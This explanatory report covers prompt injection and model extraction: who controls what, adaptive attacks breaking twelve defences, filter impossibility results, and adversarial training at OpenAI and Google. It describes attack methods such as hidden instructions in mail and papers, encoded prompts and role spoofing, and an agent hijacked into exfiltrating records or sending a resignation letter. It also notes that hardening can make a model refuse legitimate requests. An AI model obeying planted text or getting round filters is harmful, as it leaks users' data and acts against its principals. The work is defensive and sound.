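# How far AI providers can defend against prompt injection and model extraction, and who bears the remaining risk

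## Prompt injection, model extraction and the parties involved

A large language model is a program that computes a likely continuation of a given text. After suitable training, that continuation is an answer, a summary or working code. A handful of companies develop the most capable models, keep the model files on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Such a company is a *provider*. The *customer* is the organisation that builds the model into its own product or work (a "deployer" in EU law), and the *end user* is the person who submits a question or request.

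Two kinds of attack have followed the spread of these products. In *prompt injection*, planted text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *model extraction*, someone copies a model's parameters or abilities by querying it, without access to its files. Both require only a way to get text to the model, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Providers sell that access to anyone with an account, and strangers can get it free through products that read mail or browse the web.

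### How a deployed model receives text and acts

In a working product, several parties contribute to the model's input. The provider or the customer writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and might tell the model that it works for a certain shop and should keep its replies short. The user adds a request. Software then often fetches further material, such as a web page, a contract or an email, and joins everything into one sequence. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that products put delimiters between the parts, but that these are not enough to prevent confusion.

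The reason is that the model works by estimating, at each step, which token (a word or fragment of a word) is likely to come next, given all the tokens so far. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that this procedure has no separate categories for instructions and data. Training can make a model favour the system prompt over a sentence in somebody's email, but this is a learned tendency, and the model has no mechanism that enforces it.

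The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In both cases, data and instructions share a channel. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed. A programmer can send the command and the data separately, and the database will then never treat the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and he suspects they may never get one, so an engineer who takes the analogy too literally could wait for a patch that never comes. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its powers. The two disagree little in substance, since NIST is describing where the flaw sits and it, too, advises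 designing systems on the assumption that injection can happen.

A language model on its own only produces text. An *agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as reading mail, browsing or running code, through tools that a surrounding program runs for it. Rescorla calls this program the wrapper; other writers call it the harness. The wrapper sends the model the user's request with a list of tools and a description of each. The model replies with either an ordinary answer or a structured response that names a tool to call. If the response names a tool, the wrapper runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, usually without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer.

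Every tool result adds new text to the same sequence, so a ten-step task may give an attacker ten places to plant instructions. But the model has no direct access to the mail server or the database. Ordinary software carries out its requests and can block them. This kind of limit is a *system-level defence*, and it holds even when the model follows planted instructions. The broader term *safeguard* covers any protection added around a model, including a classifier (typically a second, smaller model) that screens inputs or actions and can itself make mistakes.

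### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

NIST defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is combined with a prompt written by a more trusted party. In *direct* injection, the attacker is a user who types hostile text into the product. In *indirect* injection, also called "agent hijacking", the attacker controls something the model reads while carrying out someone else's innocent request. The attacker doesn't need to use the product.

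Rescorla reports that in 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 papers on a public preprint server. The instructions asked any language model that a reviewer might use for a favourable verdict. It is unclear whether they changed any review, but the case shows that an injection can do harm even when the model has no tools, because a reviewer who asked for an honest appraisal could receive a flattering one and have no reason to doubt it. The stakes are higher when the model has tools, because it can then act on injected text that the user never sees. In a submission to NIST, Anthropic (2026), the provider of the Claude models, distinguished a manipulated chatbot, which gives a bad answer, from a manipulated agent, which takes a bad action.

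A *jailbreak* is an attempt by the user to make a model break its provider's rules, for instance to obtain weapons information that the provider has trained it to refuse. People often confuse this with prompt injection, and Willison (2024), a programmer who writes widely on the subject, complained that he kept seeing the wrong term used for jailbreaking. The confusion is partly understandable, since similar wording tricks work for both and NIST notes that planted text can itself contain a jailbreak. But a user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what he asked for, unlike a user whose agent a stranger has hijacked. A provider can respond to jailbreaks by monitoring its users and closing the worst offenders' accounts, but this does little against indirect injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

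### A shop's support agent

For example, an online shop that sells household goods might buy access to a provider's model and build a support agent with three tools: one to read incoming mail, one to look up orders and customer records, and one to send email. Usually, a shopper writes to ask where a parcel is, and the agent finds the order and replies without an employee's involvement.

The shop receives an email that looks like a complaint about a late delivery. Part of it, perhaps hidden from human readers, is written for the model instead of the staff. It is a request, disguised as a legitimate instruction, to send other customers' records to an address outside the shop. If the attack works, the agent looks up the records and emails them. Nobody has stolen a password, both tools have worked as the shop built them to, and the provider's service has run normally.

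Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on how it reaches the model. This one is indirect because the agent reads the message in mail that it processes for the shop. If the attacker had typed the same words into a chat window on the shop's website, the injection would be direct. A shopper who used that window to try to get forbidden weapons information from the model would be attempting a jailbreak, which would not involve the customer records.

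The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes almost the same theft in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The Forum attributes it to a combination that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. The Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, limiting what the agent can access in the inbox, or allowing outbound mail only to approved recipients.

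A shop cannot usefully restrict who writes to its support address, because the address exists to hear from strangers. Limiting what the agent can access looks more promising. David C passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing material from some party should keep only that party's privileges. Under that rule, an agent answering a shopper's mail would see only that shopper's orders. However, it could not tell an aunt what happened to a present her nephew ordered for her. The Forum concedes that tighter scope can make an agent less useful.

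### What extraction can take

Writers use "model extraction" to mean different things. In NIST's glossary, it means learning details of a model's architecture or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output). The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses the term for systematically querying a model to get material for training a new one, and treats "distillation attack" as a synonym.

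*Recovery of parameters* is the stricter form of extraction, in which the attacker works backwards from the model's outputs to the numbers that produced them. NIST cites work by Jagielski and colleagues showing that exact recovery of a whole model is impossible, and that even a copy that behaves equivalently is NP-hard to extract, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. It also cites Carlini and colleagues, who recovered one layer of some commercial language models, along with an internal dimension that the providers had not published. The two findings are compatible because Carlini and colleagues recovered only a small part of each model.

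*Distillation* means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's abilities but has different parameters and possibly a different design. Developers commonly distil their own large models into small ones that run cheaply or fit on a phone. Google sells distillation as a service but forbids anyone to distil its Gemini models without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also distinguishes cases by permission. Authorised distillation happens inside a company or under a permissive licence, while adversarial distillation often breaks the provider's terms and relies on covert or indirect access. A provider can seldom tell from a single query which kind it is seeing, since people send the same sort of query for ordinary reasons.

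In *disclosure of a system prompt*, the attacker gets the product to reveal its standing instructions, which may hold a good deal of a customer's expertise, but doesn't copy any part of the model. Rescorla doubts that anyone can prevent this completely, partly because the attacker has to succeed only once. He cites advice from the software-security project OWASP that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. If the shop puts a password in the support agent's system prompt, it has made a mistake that no provider can fix.

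### Reading an attack success rate

Claims about defences rest on tests, which differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. A *static test* runs a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, but developers can train a model until it passes. An *adaptive attacker* observes how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. NIST warns that new defences often appear very powerful but quickly prove weak against attacks their designers had not foreseen. It wants researchers to try to break the defences they propose.

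The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack works. These two ways of counting can give very different figures. If testers make 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeed once in every scenario, the rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

An attack's success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a chance of about 10%, and a hundred give about 63%. Sending a hundred emails to a shop costs almost nothing. Independence is a rough assumption. Repeating a message that the model always ignores achieves nothing, and an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance than the formula gives.

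*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a report from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, describes a public contest in indirect prompt injection. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, though some failed far more often than others.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the provider's and the customer's protections are in place. David C tells security teams to expect some residual risk from prompt injection whatever product they buy, and says that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system cannot tolerate it. In the shop's case, the risk depends on the chance that a hostile message gets through, which the provider can try to reduce, and on the number of records the agent could then send, which only the shop can reduce.

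### Who controls what, and who loses first

The table shows who controls what for a hosted model like the one the shop uses. It includes companies that supply tools because a tool's output goes straight into the model's input.

| Party | Model | Safeguards | Tool permissions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Trains and runs it; sets its rules | Screens inputs and outputs; watches accounts for signs of extraction | Can offer controls, but does not choose the shop's settings | Receives whatever the customer's product sends |
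| Customer (the shop) | Chooses it; writes the system prompt; sometimes tunes it | Adds filters, logs, isolation and approval steps | Decides which tools the agent has and what each may do | Decides which records the agent can reach |
| Tool supplier | No control | Can restrict its own tool | Decides what its tool is able to do | Controls what the tool returns |
| End user | No control | Can approve or refuse an action, if the product asks | Grants and revokes them for a personal agent; has no say over the shop's | Supplies messages and personal details |
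| Attacker, injection | No control | Can probe them and adapt | Has none, and borrows the agent's | Writes something that the agent will read |
| Attacker, extraction | Can only query it | Can try to avoid notice | Needs none | Chooses the queries and keeps the answers |

In its submission to NIST, Anthropic divides the work along similar lines. It says model developers still need to improve robustness, while deployers can use established practices such as isolating the agent, granting it only the privileges it needs and keeping logs. A provider has an interest in giving its customers a long list of duties, but David C, who sells no models, also emphasizes limits outside the model, and the division matches the parts of the system each party can control. In a separate post on agents, Anthropic adds that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or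 a tool with too much freedom.

The two attacks harm different parties. When the hostile email works, the shop loses its records and its shoppers lose their privacy, but the provider loses nothing directly. NIST observes that indirect injection often harms the model's primary user. Extraction instead harms the provider, which loses the advantage it paid to develop. Google's group finds that extraction does not typically threaten average users, and that the risk is concentrated among model developers and companies that offer models as a service.

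Extraction can harm customers as well as providers. A customer that has tuned a model for, say, financial analysis can become a target, and a leaked system prompt is usually the customer's property. Extraction can also lead to wider harm later, since a distilled copy may lack the original's safety measures, and knowledge of a model's parameters makes stronger attacks on that model possible.

Who bears the loss first still affects incentives. In extraction, the provider is the victim, and it also runs the servers and sees the queries, so it has the motive and some of the means to respond. In injection, the motive and the means are split between different parties. Only the provider can retrain a closed model, and only the shop can restrict its agent's tools. The shoppers whose addresses leak can do neither and may not know that a model reads their mail. Contracts and statutes determine how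 much of the shoppers' and the shop's losses the provider bears.

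## Why defences stay incomplete: twelve defences tested against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their methods to each one. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the twelve defences is a Google product, so the criticism came partly from the providers' own researchers.

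### The defences and their attackers

The twelve defences work in four ways. Prompting defences change the text around untrusted material without changing the model. Training defences adjust the model using examples of attacks. Filters are classifiers that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. Secret-based checks rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden test that the model will fail if it is following planted instructions.

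Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles mail, files and bookings while attackers plant text in its tool results to divert it. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which guard against jailbreaks, were tested on a set of requests for harmful material. StruQ and Data Sentinel had narrower tests without tools, in which the attacker had to force a fixed phrase into the answer or swap one classification task for another.

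| Kind | Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to set trusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds wording that an optimiser has tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
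| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore commands in the data part of its input | Every case tried |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Screens text with a small classifier | About 90% or more |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 71% |
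| Filter | Model Armor | Screens text with Google's proprietary filter | About 90% or more |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret | MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attackers differ from row to row and Data Sentinel's figure isn't an attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing them. But the same defence can be compared under static and adaptive attack. For example, AgentDojo's ready-made attacks worked against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the adaptive search worked 96% of the time.

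Most of the attack methods were automated. One used gradients, numerical signals from inside the model that indicate which changes to a text bring it closer to the attacker's goal. This method is still unreliable for text, and the team tried it on only one defence. Two other methods had a language model write the attacks and improve them from feedback. The team also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The contestants and an automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search broke 69% of them, while the contestants as a group broke all 29. The best individual among those who attempted every combination broke 75%.

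### What the rates measure

In the AgentDojo tests, a scenario counted as broken if the search found one working text within 800 queries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, which someone writing to a shop's support address could easily send.

However, these attackers had more help than someone emailing the shop would have. The search received the filters' confidence scores, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened. Someone emailing the shop would see a reply at best. He could buy access to the same model and practise on it, but he would have to guess at the shop's system prompt and filters. Nasr and colleagues deliberately chose a strong attacker, following the security research convention that a defence should hold against someone who knows its design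 and has plenty of computing power. Their figures show whether a defence can be broken, but are much weaker evidence of how often criminals will break it.

The results also depended heavily on the model, which the headline figure doesn't show. Without any added defence, the search broke 100% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% with GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting reduced these figures to 99% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5 Mini. Gemini behind Model Armor, at 90%, was still easier to break than GPT-5 Mini with no defence. OpenAI's training of GPT-5 Mini apparently protected it more than most defences a customer could add to a more vulnerable model. But AgentDojo's static attacks had scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini, so a buyer who relied on them would have thought it immune.

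### The argument for incompleteness

One could read all this as a story about twelve weak defences, with the thirteenth still to come. There is a more general argument that no defence within the model, or in a filter beside it, can be complete. It has four premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel.
2. The model tells them apart by a learned tendency, which training has fitted to a finite set of examples.
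3. An attacker can choose inputs unlike those examples.
4. A filter weaker than the model it guards can miss something that the model understands.

If the premises hold, good results on known attacks do not show that the model will resist the next one. The argument doesn't prove that every model has a vulnerability. The evidence for actual vulnerabilities comes from experiments like the one above, and Nasr and colleagues note that failing to break a defence in an experiment cannot prove that it is robust.

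### Why SQL injection had a clean repair

SQL injection shows what a complete defence would look like. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. The database interprets the command with a placeholder where the visitor's text will go, then inserts the text as a value, so no wording can change the command. This works for every possible input, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack to be safe from it.

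As a second example, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre cites some ARM processors, which tag each piece of memory with its purpose and enforce the separation. He argues that current defences against prompt injection only try to overlay a similar distinction on a technology that has none. Even the fix for SQL injection spread slowly. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies put language models into most of their applications.

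His account needs one qualification, because modern models do receive something that looks like a separate channel. The software that runs a model places reserved tokens between messages and labels each message's source, such as the user or a tool. If a web page contains an imitation of such a token, the software converts it into ordinary text, so a genuine marker can never come from an outsider. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that even a two-layer network could identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker. But nothing forces a model to use this information, whereas a database must treat whatever fills the gap in its query as data.

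Even if an agent knew who wrote each piece of text, it would still have to judge which of the writer's requests to grant. A value in a database query never needs to influence the command, but an agent reads outside text so that the text can influence what it does. The email from a shopper who wants her parcel sent to a neighbour is untrusted data, but it also contains a request that the shop wants its agent to handle. Many of the successful attacks in the twelve-defence experiment exploited this overlap by presenting the attacker's task as a routine step in the user's task.

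### A learned sense of who is speaking

Providers train their models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. If models reliably followed the labels that mark where text comes from, this training would come close to giving instructions a separate channel from data. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines whether they do, and distinguishes two ways a model might resist a planted command. The model might treat the command as having no authority because it came from a web page, which would work for any wording. Or it might reject the command because it resembles attacks from its training, which would work only for familiar attacks.

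To find out which, they built *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in the labels for user, tool and other roles, and trained the probes to tell which label surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then put text that sounded like a user under a tool label. Across four models, the probes gave "user" a probability of 76–88% and "tool" at most 20%. If the label had determined how the models represented the text's role, "tool" would have scored highest.

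Attacks succeeded more often when this internal confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate was 2% among the attempts that the probes scored as least user-like and 70% among the most user-like. In another test, on six models, the planted text imitated the style of a model's own reasoning. Ordinary injections had worked 0–2% of the time on five of the models and 26% on the sixth. The imitation raised the rates to 56–70%. In the chat version of the test, rewriting the false reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This is the best evidence that the style was the cause, because little else had changed.

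Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorised attacks, which is a broad claim for such a narrow sample. All six models in the attack tests came from OpenAI, and the four with probes had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, which leaves out the largest systems.

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues published a test of newer and more varied models. They compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the user asked for it and when planted text posing as the user did. The rates were similar for Claude Opus 5 (28.6% for the user and 29.7% for planted text) and GPT-5.4 (49.8% and 47.8%), and close to equal for two Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better, with planted text about two-thirds as effective as the user's own request.

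The set-up favoured the attacker, who could place any characters in a tool's output. A product that strips out suspicious formatting would block some of these attempts. Claude Opus 5 also declined about 70% of the malicious tasks whoever seemed to be asking, so it could often refuse a harmful task even when it misjudged who was speaking. This protection is weaker when the task looks innocent. In a second test, where the attacker wanted only ordinary office chores, the success rate was above 95% for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%. The shop would lose its customer records through an ordinary chore of this kind, forwarding an email.

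### Inputs unlike the training examples

The standard explanation for failures on unfamiliar inputs comes from research on jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls it *mismatched generalisation*. A model first learns from a large and varied body of text, picking up languages, codes and formats that nobody set out to teach it. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, so it misses some inputs that the model can understand. The model responds to those inputs without its usual caution.

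Their clearest case was a common way of encoding text as letters and digits. The attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read requests in this form. GPT-4's greater capability made it vulnerable, because it could read the encoded requests and sometimes answered ones it would have refused in plain English. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test set, at least one other attack worked.

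These models are obsolete and the tricks are old, but the explanation has held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for it from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

For injection, Edelman and colleagues tested the idea directly on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that misjudged who was speaking when planted text imitated either the content of a user's message or the formatting around it. They trained one copy against imitations of content and another against imitations of formatting. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. Training on formatting gave no protection against imitations of content. Training on content helped slightly against a few imitations of formatting, but not against the format Qwen uses.

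In a small model built to study the problem, training against attacks replaced one weakness with another. Before the training, the model judged who was speaking by the content of the text and ignored false formatting. Afterwards it ignored misleading content but relied on formatting, whether genuine or false. A developer who tested it only on the old attack would have recorded a great improvement and missed the new weakness.

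Developers can add more training examples. Edelman and colleagues accept that future training may entirely solve the kind of imitation they studied, though they call this approach brittle. Research on image classifiers found that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, but that generating new attacks during training gives meaningful protection against attacks of the same kind. OpenAI now similarly trains its models against an automated attacker. Language attacks are harder to cover because nobody can list all the kinds. A small change to an image has a measurable size, while a persuasive email can take any form that a reader would understand.

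Making a model more suspicious can also lead it to refuse legitimate requests. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that cannot tell who is speaking has to distrust a dangerous-looking request from anyone, including its own user. If the shop's agent learned to resist every request for customer data, it might refuse a shopper who asked for her own order history.

### Filters weaker than the model

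A provider can add a filter without changing the model, but the filter has to read every message, so there is pressure to make it small and cheap. Wei and colleagues warned that such a filter may miss harmful content in an encoded message that it cannot decode but the model can. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that the safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

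Two groups have tried to formalise this intuition mathematically. In *LLM Censorship* (2023) and its conference version, *Position* (2024), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues studied filters that classify text by its meaning. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being malicious. A filter would need such a procedure to assess any program a model might read or write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is still hard in practice.

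Their other argument applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher, and that the filter has no information about which one the user chose. For any harmless-looking output, some transformation turns a forbidden text into that output. A filter that must also block disguised forbidden texts therefore has to block everything, and the only other consistent policy is to allow everything. This extreme result follows from a very strict standard, under which even "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" is suspect because two people could have agreed that it means something else. A real attacker cannot tailor a cipher to an output he hasn't seen, so he would need a general method such as encryption.

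Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalised the gap between filter and model in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle and embeds the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot detect anything unusual in the prompt.

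The theorem comes with conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist, which is a cryptographic assumption and not a proven fact.
- Ordinary prompts must be varied enough for the hostile one to blend in.
- The filter may query the model during its own training but cannot see inside it.
- The vulnerable model is one that the team constructs for the proof.

Because of the last condition, the theorem shows only that some model exists which no fast outside filter can protect. It leaves open whether any model on the market is like that. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real attacks before. Some of their other theorems show that much stronger prompt filters can also fail, but only if the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses. An ordinary provider has no reason to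 build such a model. Another theorem covers output filters, even those that run longer than the model, but it applies only when the harm in the answer is hard for anyone to recognise.

All of this work concerns harmful content, and it applies unevenly to injection. The theorem about prompts transfers rather well, because it needs only a text that the filter passes and the model follows, whether that means writing a recipe for a weapon or sending an email. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports a loosely similar attack on a commercial product. A researcher got the Grok assistant to act on encrypted instructions in a web page, which filters apparently missed because they scan text without decrypting it.

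The argument about outputs applies less well to injection, because it requires someone who receives the disguised output and can decode it, as the user does in a jailbreak. In an injection the user is the victim, but the attacker can still decode whatever the agent sends him, so a filter that searches outgoing mail for customer records might miss an encoded copy. The recipient's address can't be disguised this way because the mail server needs the real one to deliver the email, so ordinary software can check it against an approved list without understanding the message. Consistent with this, Glukhov and colleagues accept that restricting a model to pre-approved outputs can work, though it makes the model less useful, and they recommend treating the whole issue as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring.

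The impossibility results also do not rule out a filter that reads the model's internal state, and Edelman and colleagues built one. The software that runs a model always has a record of which text came from a tool, so they trained a probe to detect whether the model was internally treating that text as a tool's output or as something else. A mismatch between the two suggests an injection. On attacks absent from its training data, the probe separated clean from hostile text almost perfectly. Asking the model who had written each passage worked much less well. When the planted text included an instruction about how to answer, Gemma 4 31B identified almost none of the injections and Qwen3.5-27B only a quarter.

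The probe catches only text that passes for another speaker. An email that openly comes from a stranger and persuades the agent to do something would not trigger it. The probe also shifts responsibility to the provider. The shop cannot read the internal activity of a model it rents, so only the provider can run this kind of check. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

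### Low attack rates and human fraud

Some attack success rates from 2026 are very low, but how much a low rate proves about practical risk depends on who was attacking. The static tests on GPT-5 Mini gave 0%, and so did some of the ordinary injections in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, before a different kind of text raised the figure above 50%.

Even a good test can't rule out a successful attack. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.3% bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the test, not to techniques the testers didn't try.

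Another objection is that even careful employees fall for clever fraud, and companies employ people anyway. Models do fail in ways that people rarely would, though the gap may be narrowing. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and also tells the worker to hand over the cash in the drawer, which no worker would do.

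The objection is right that nobody demands perfection from staff. Employers use spending limits and second signatures to restrict what one deceived person can do, and David C recommends the same approach for language models. But agents differ from staff in two ways. A clerk who keeps receiving the same odd request will probably mention it to a colleague, whereas an agent may treat each message as if it were the first. And a fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with another, whereas thousands of businesses may run the same model, so a text that deceives one shop's agent has a fair chance of deceiving the next.

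People who work on these defences mostly accept that the problem is open. Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### What an incomplete defence is worth

A defence without a guarantee can still make an attacker's work much harder. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six submissions for an even chance of success in the first case and more than 170 in the second. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the success rate was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). These comparisons are rough because the contestants varied in skill and effort, but they show that one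 incomplete defence can be much more effective than another.

A defence can also make the agent less useful to the customer. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks without protection but only 39% behind the Protect AI Detector, and the adaptive search still broke 90% of scenarios. With those results, the shop's agent would fail most honest customers and remain vulnerable to a persistent attacker. With PromptGuard, the model still completed 72% of tasks, but the success rate of static attacks fell only from 30% to 26%. Nasr and colleagues nonetheless call detectors "useful" if limited, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

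The team left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent sets its plan before reading any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, no attack on such a system could succeed, however it was worded. This design is much closer to the parameterised query, but it suits only some tasks.

David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how theirs reduces it. When buyers estimate the possible damage, he says, they should assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He also recommends keeping full logs, because an attacker will probably have to refine the injected text over many attempts, and the failed tool calls can reveal the attack. A defence that raises the number of attempts from six to 170 gives the shop far more chances to notice, provided somebody reads the logs.

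## How OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI retrained the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas web browser after the company's own automated attacker found a new way to hijack the agent. In this method, called *adversarial training*, a developer collects attacks that work on a model and trains the model to resist them. OpenAI has since used it on a much larger scale, and its published results show what the method achieves and where the evidence is weak.

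### The Atlas browser agent

The Atlas agent reads web pages, clicks, and types in the user's browser. Companies usually look for weaknesses in such a product by *red-teaming*, which means paying people to attack it. But people write attacks too slowly to produce enough for training a large model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated substitute, a language model trained by *reinforcement learning* to attack the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

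The attacking model drafts a piece of planted text and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before producing a final version. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, and it hopes this advantage will let its own attacker find weaknesses first.

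Reinforcement learning suits an automated attacker because a hijacking may take many steps, and often the only clear sign of success is the harmful action at the end. OpenAI reports attacks that steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, some using methods that its human testers had not found and outside reports had not described.

In the published demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email, treats its text as an instruction and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

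OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, mainly against attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users along with stronger safeguards around the model. The post is evidence that the attacker found real weaknesses, but it gives no attack success rates from before or after the change, so it doesn't show how far the retraining fixed them. OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to give it narrow tasks. It also advised them to read the agent's confirmation requests before it sends an email or buys something, a check that, done carefully, would have stopped the resignation letter.

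### Google's earlier work on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) describes a similar, earlier cycle at Google DeepMind, which attacked Gemini 2.0 and used the results to train Gemini 2.5. The researchers tried to make the model send a user's private details, such as a passport number, to an outsider. A highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop.

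The team generated thousands of successful attacks and placed them in varied conversations. For each one, they produced a correct response, in which the model ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added reinforcement learning.

The team first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks worked 92% of the time on the old model and 18% of the time on the new one. Then the team let its attack methods adapt to Gemini 2.5. The most effective was TAP, in which one language model keeps rewriting an attack and drops the weaker drafts. After about 2,200 queries, TAP produced a text that worked in 94.6% of test conversations involving a calendar tool. The same method had reached 100% against Gemini 2.0. In conversations involving email, its success rate fell more, from 99.8% on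 Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5.

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference. Training did carry over to the calendar tool for the other two attack methods. The success rate of one of them, which searches for strings of odd-looking tokens, fell from 98.6% to zero there. Training was much less effective against attacks that used fluent, persuasive text.

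Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive tests. Those tests used the same three attack methods that had supplied the training data, so they provide little evidence of how the model would withstand a different method. The team calls adversarial training necessary but not sufficient.

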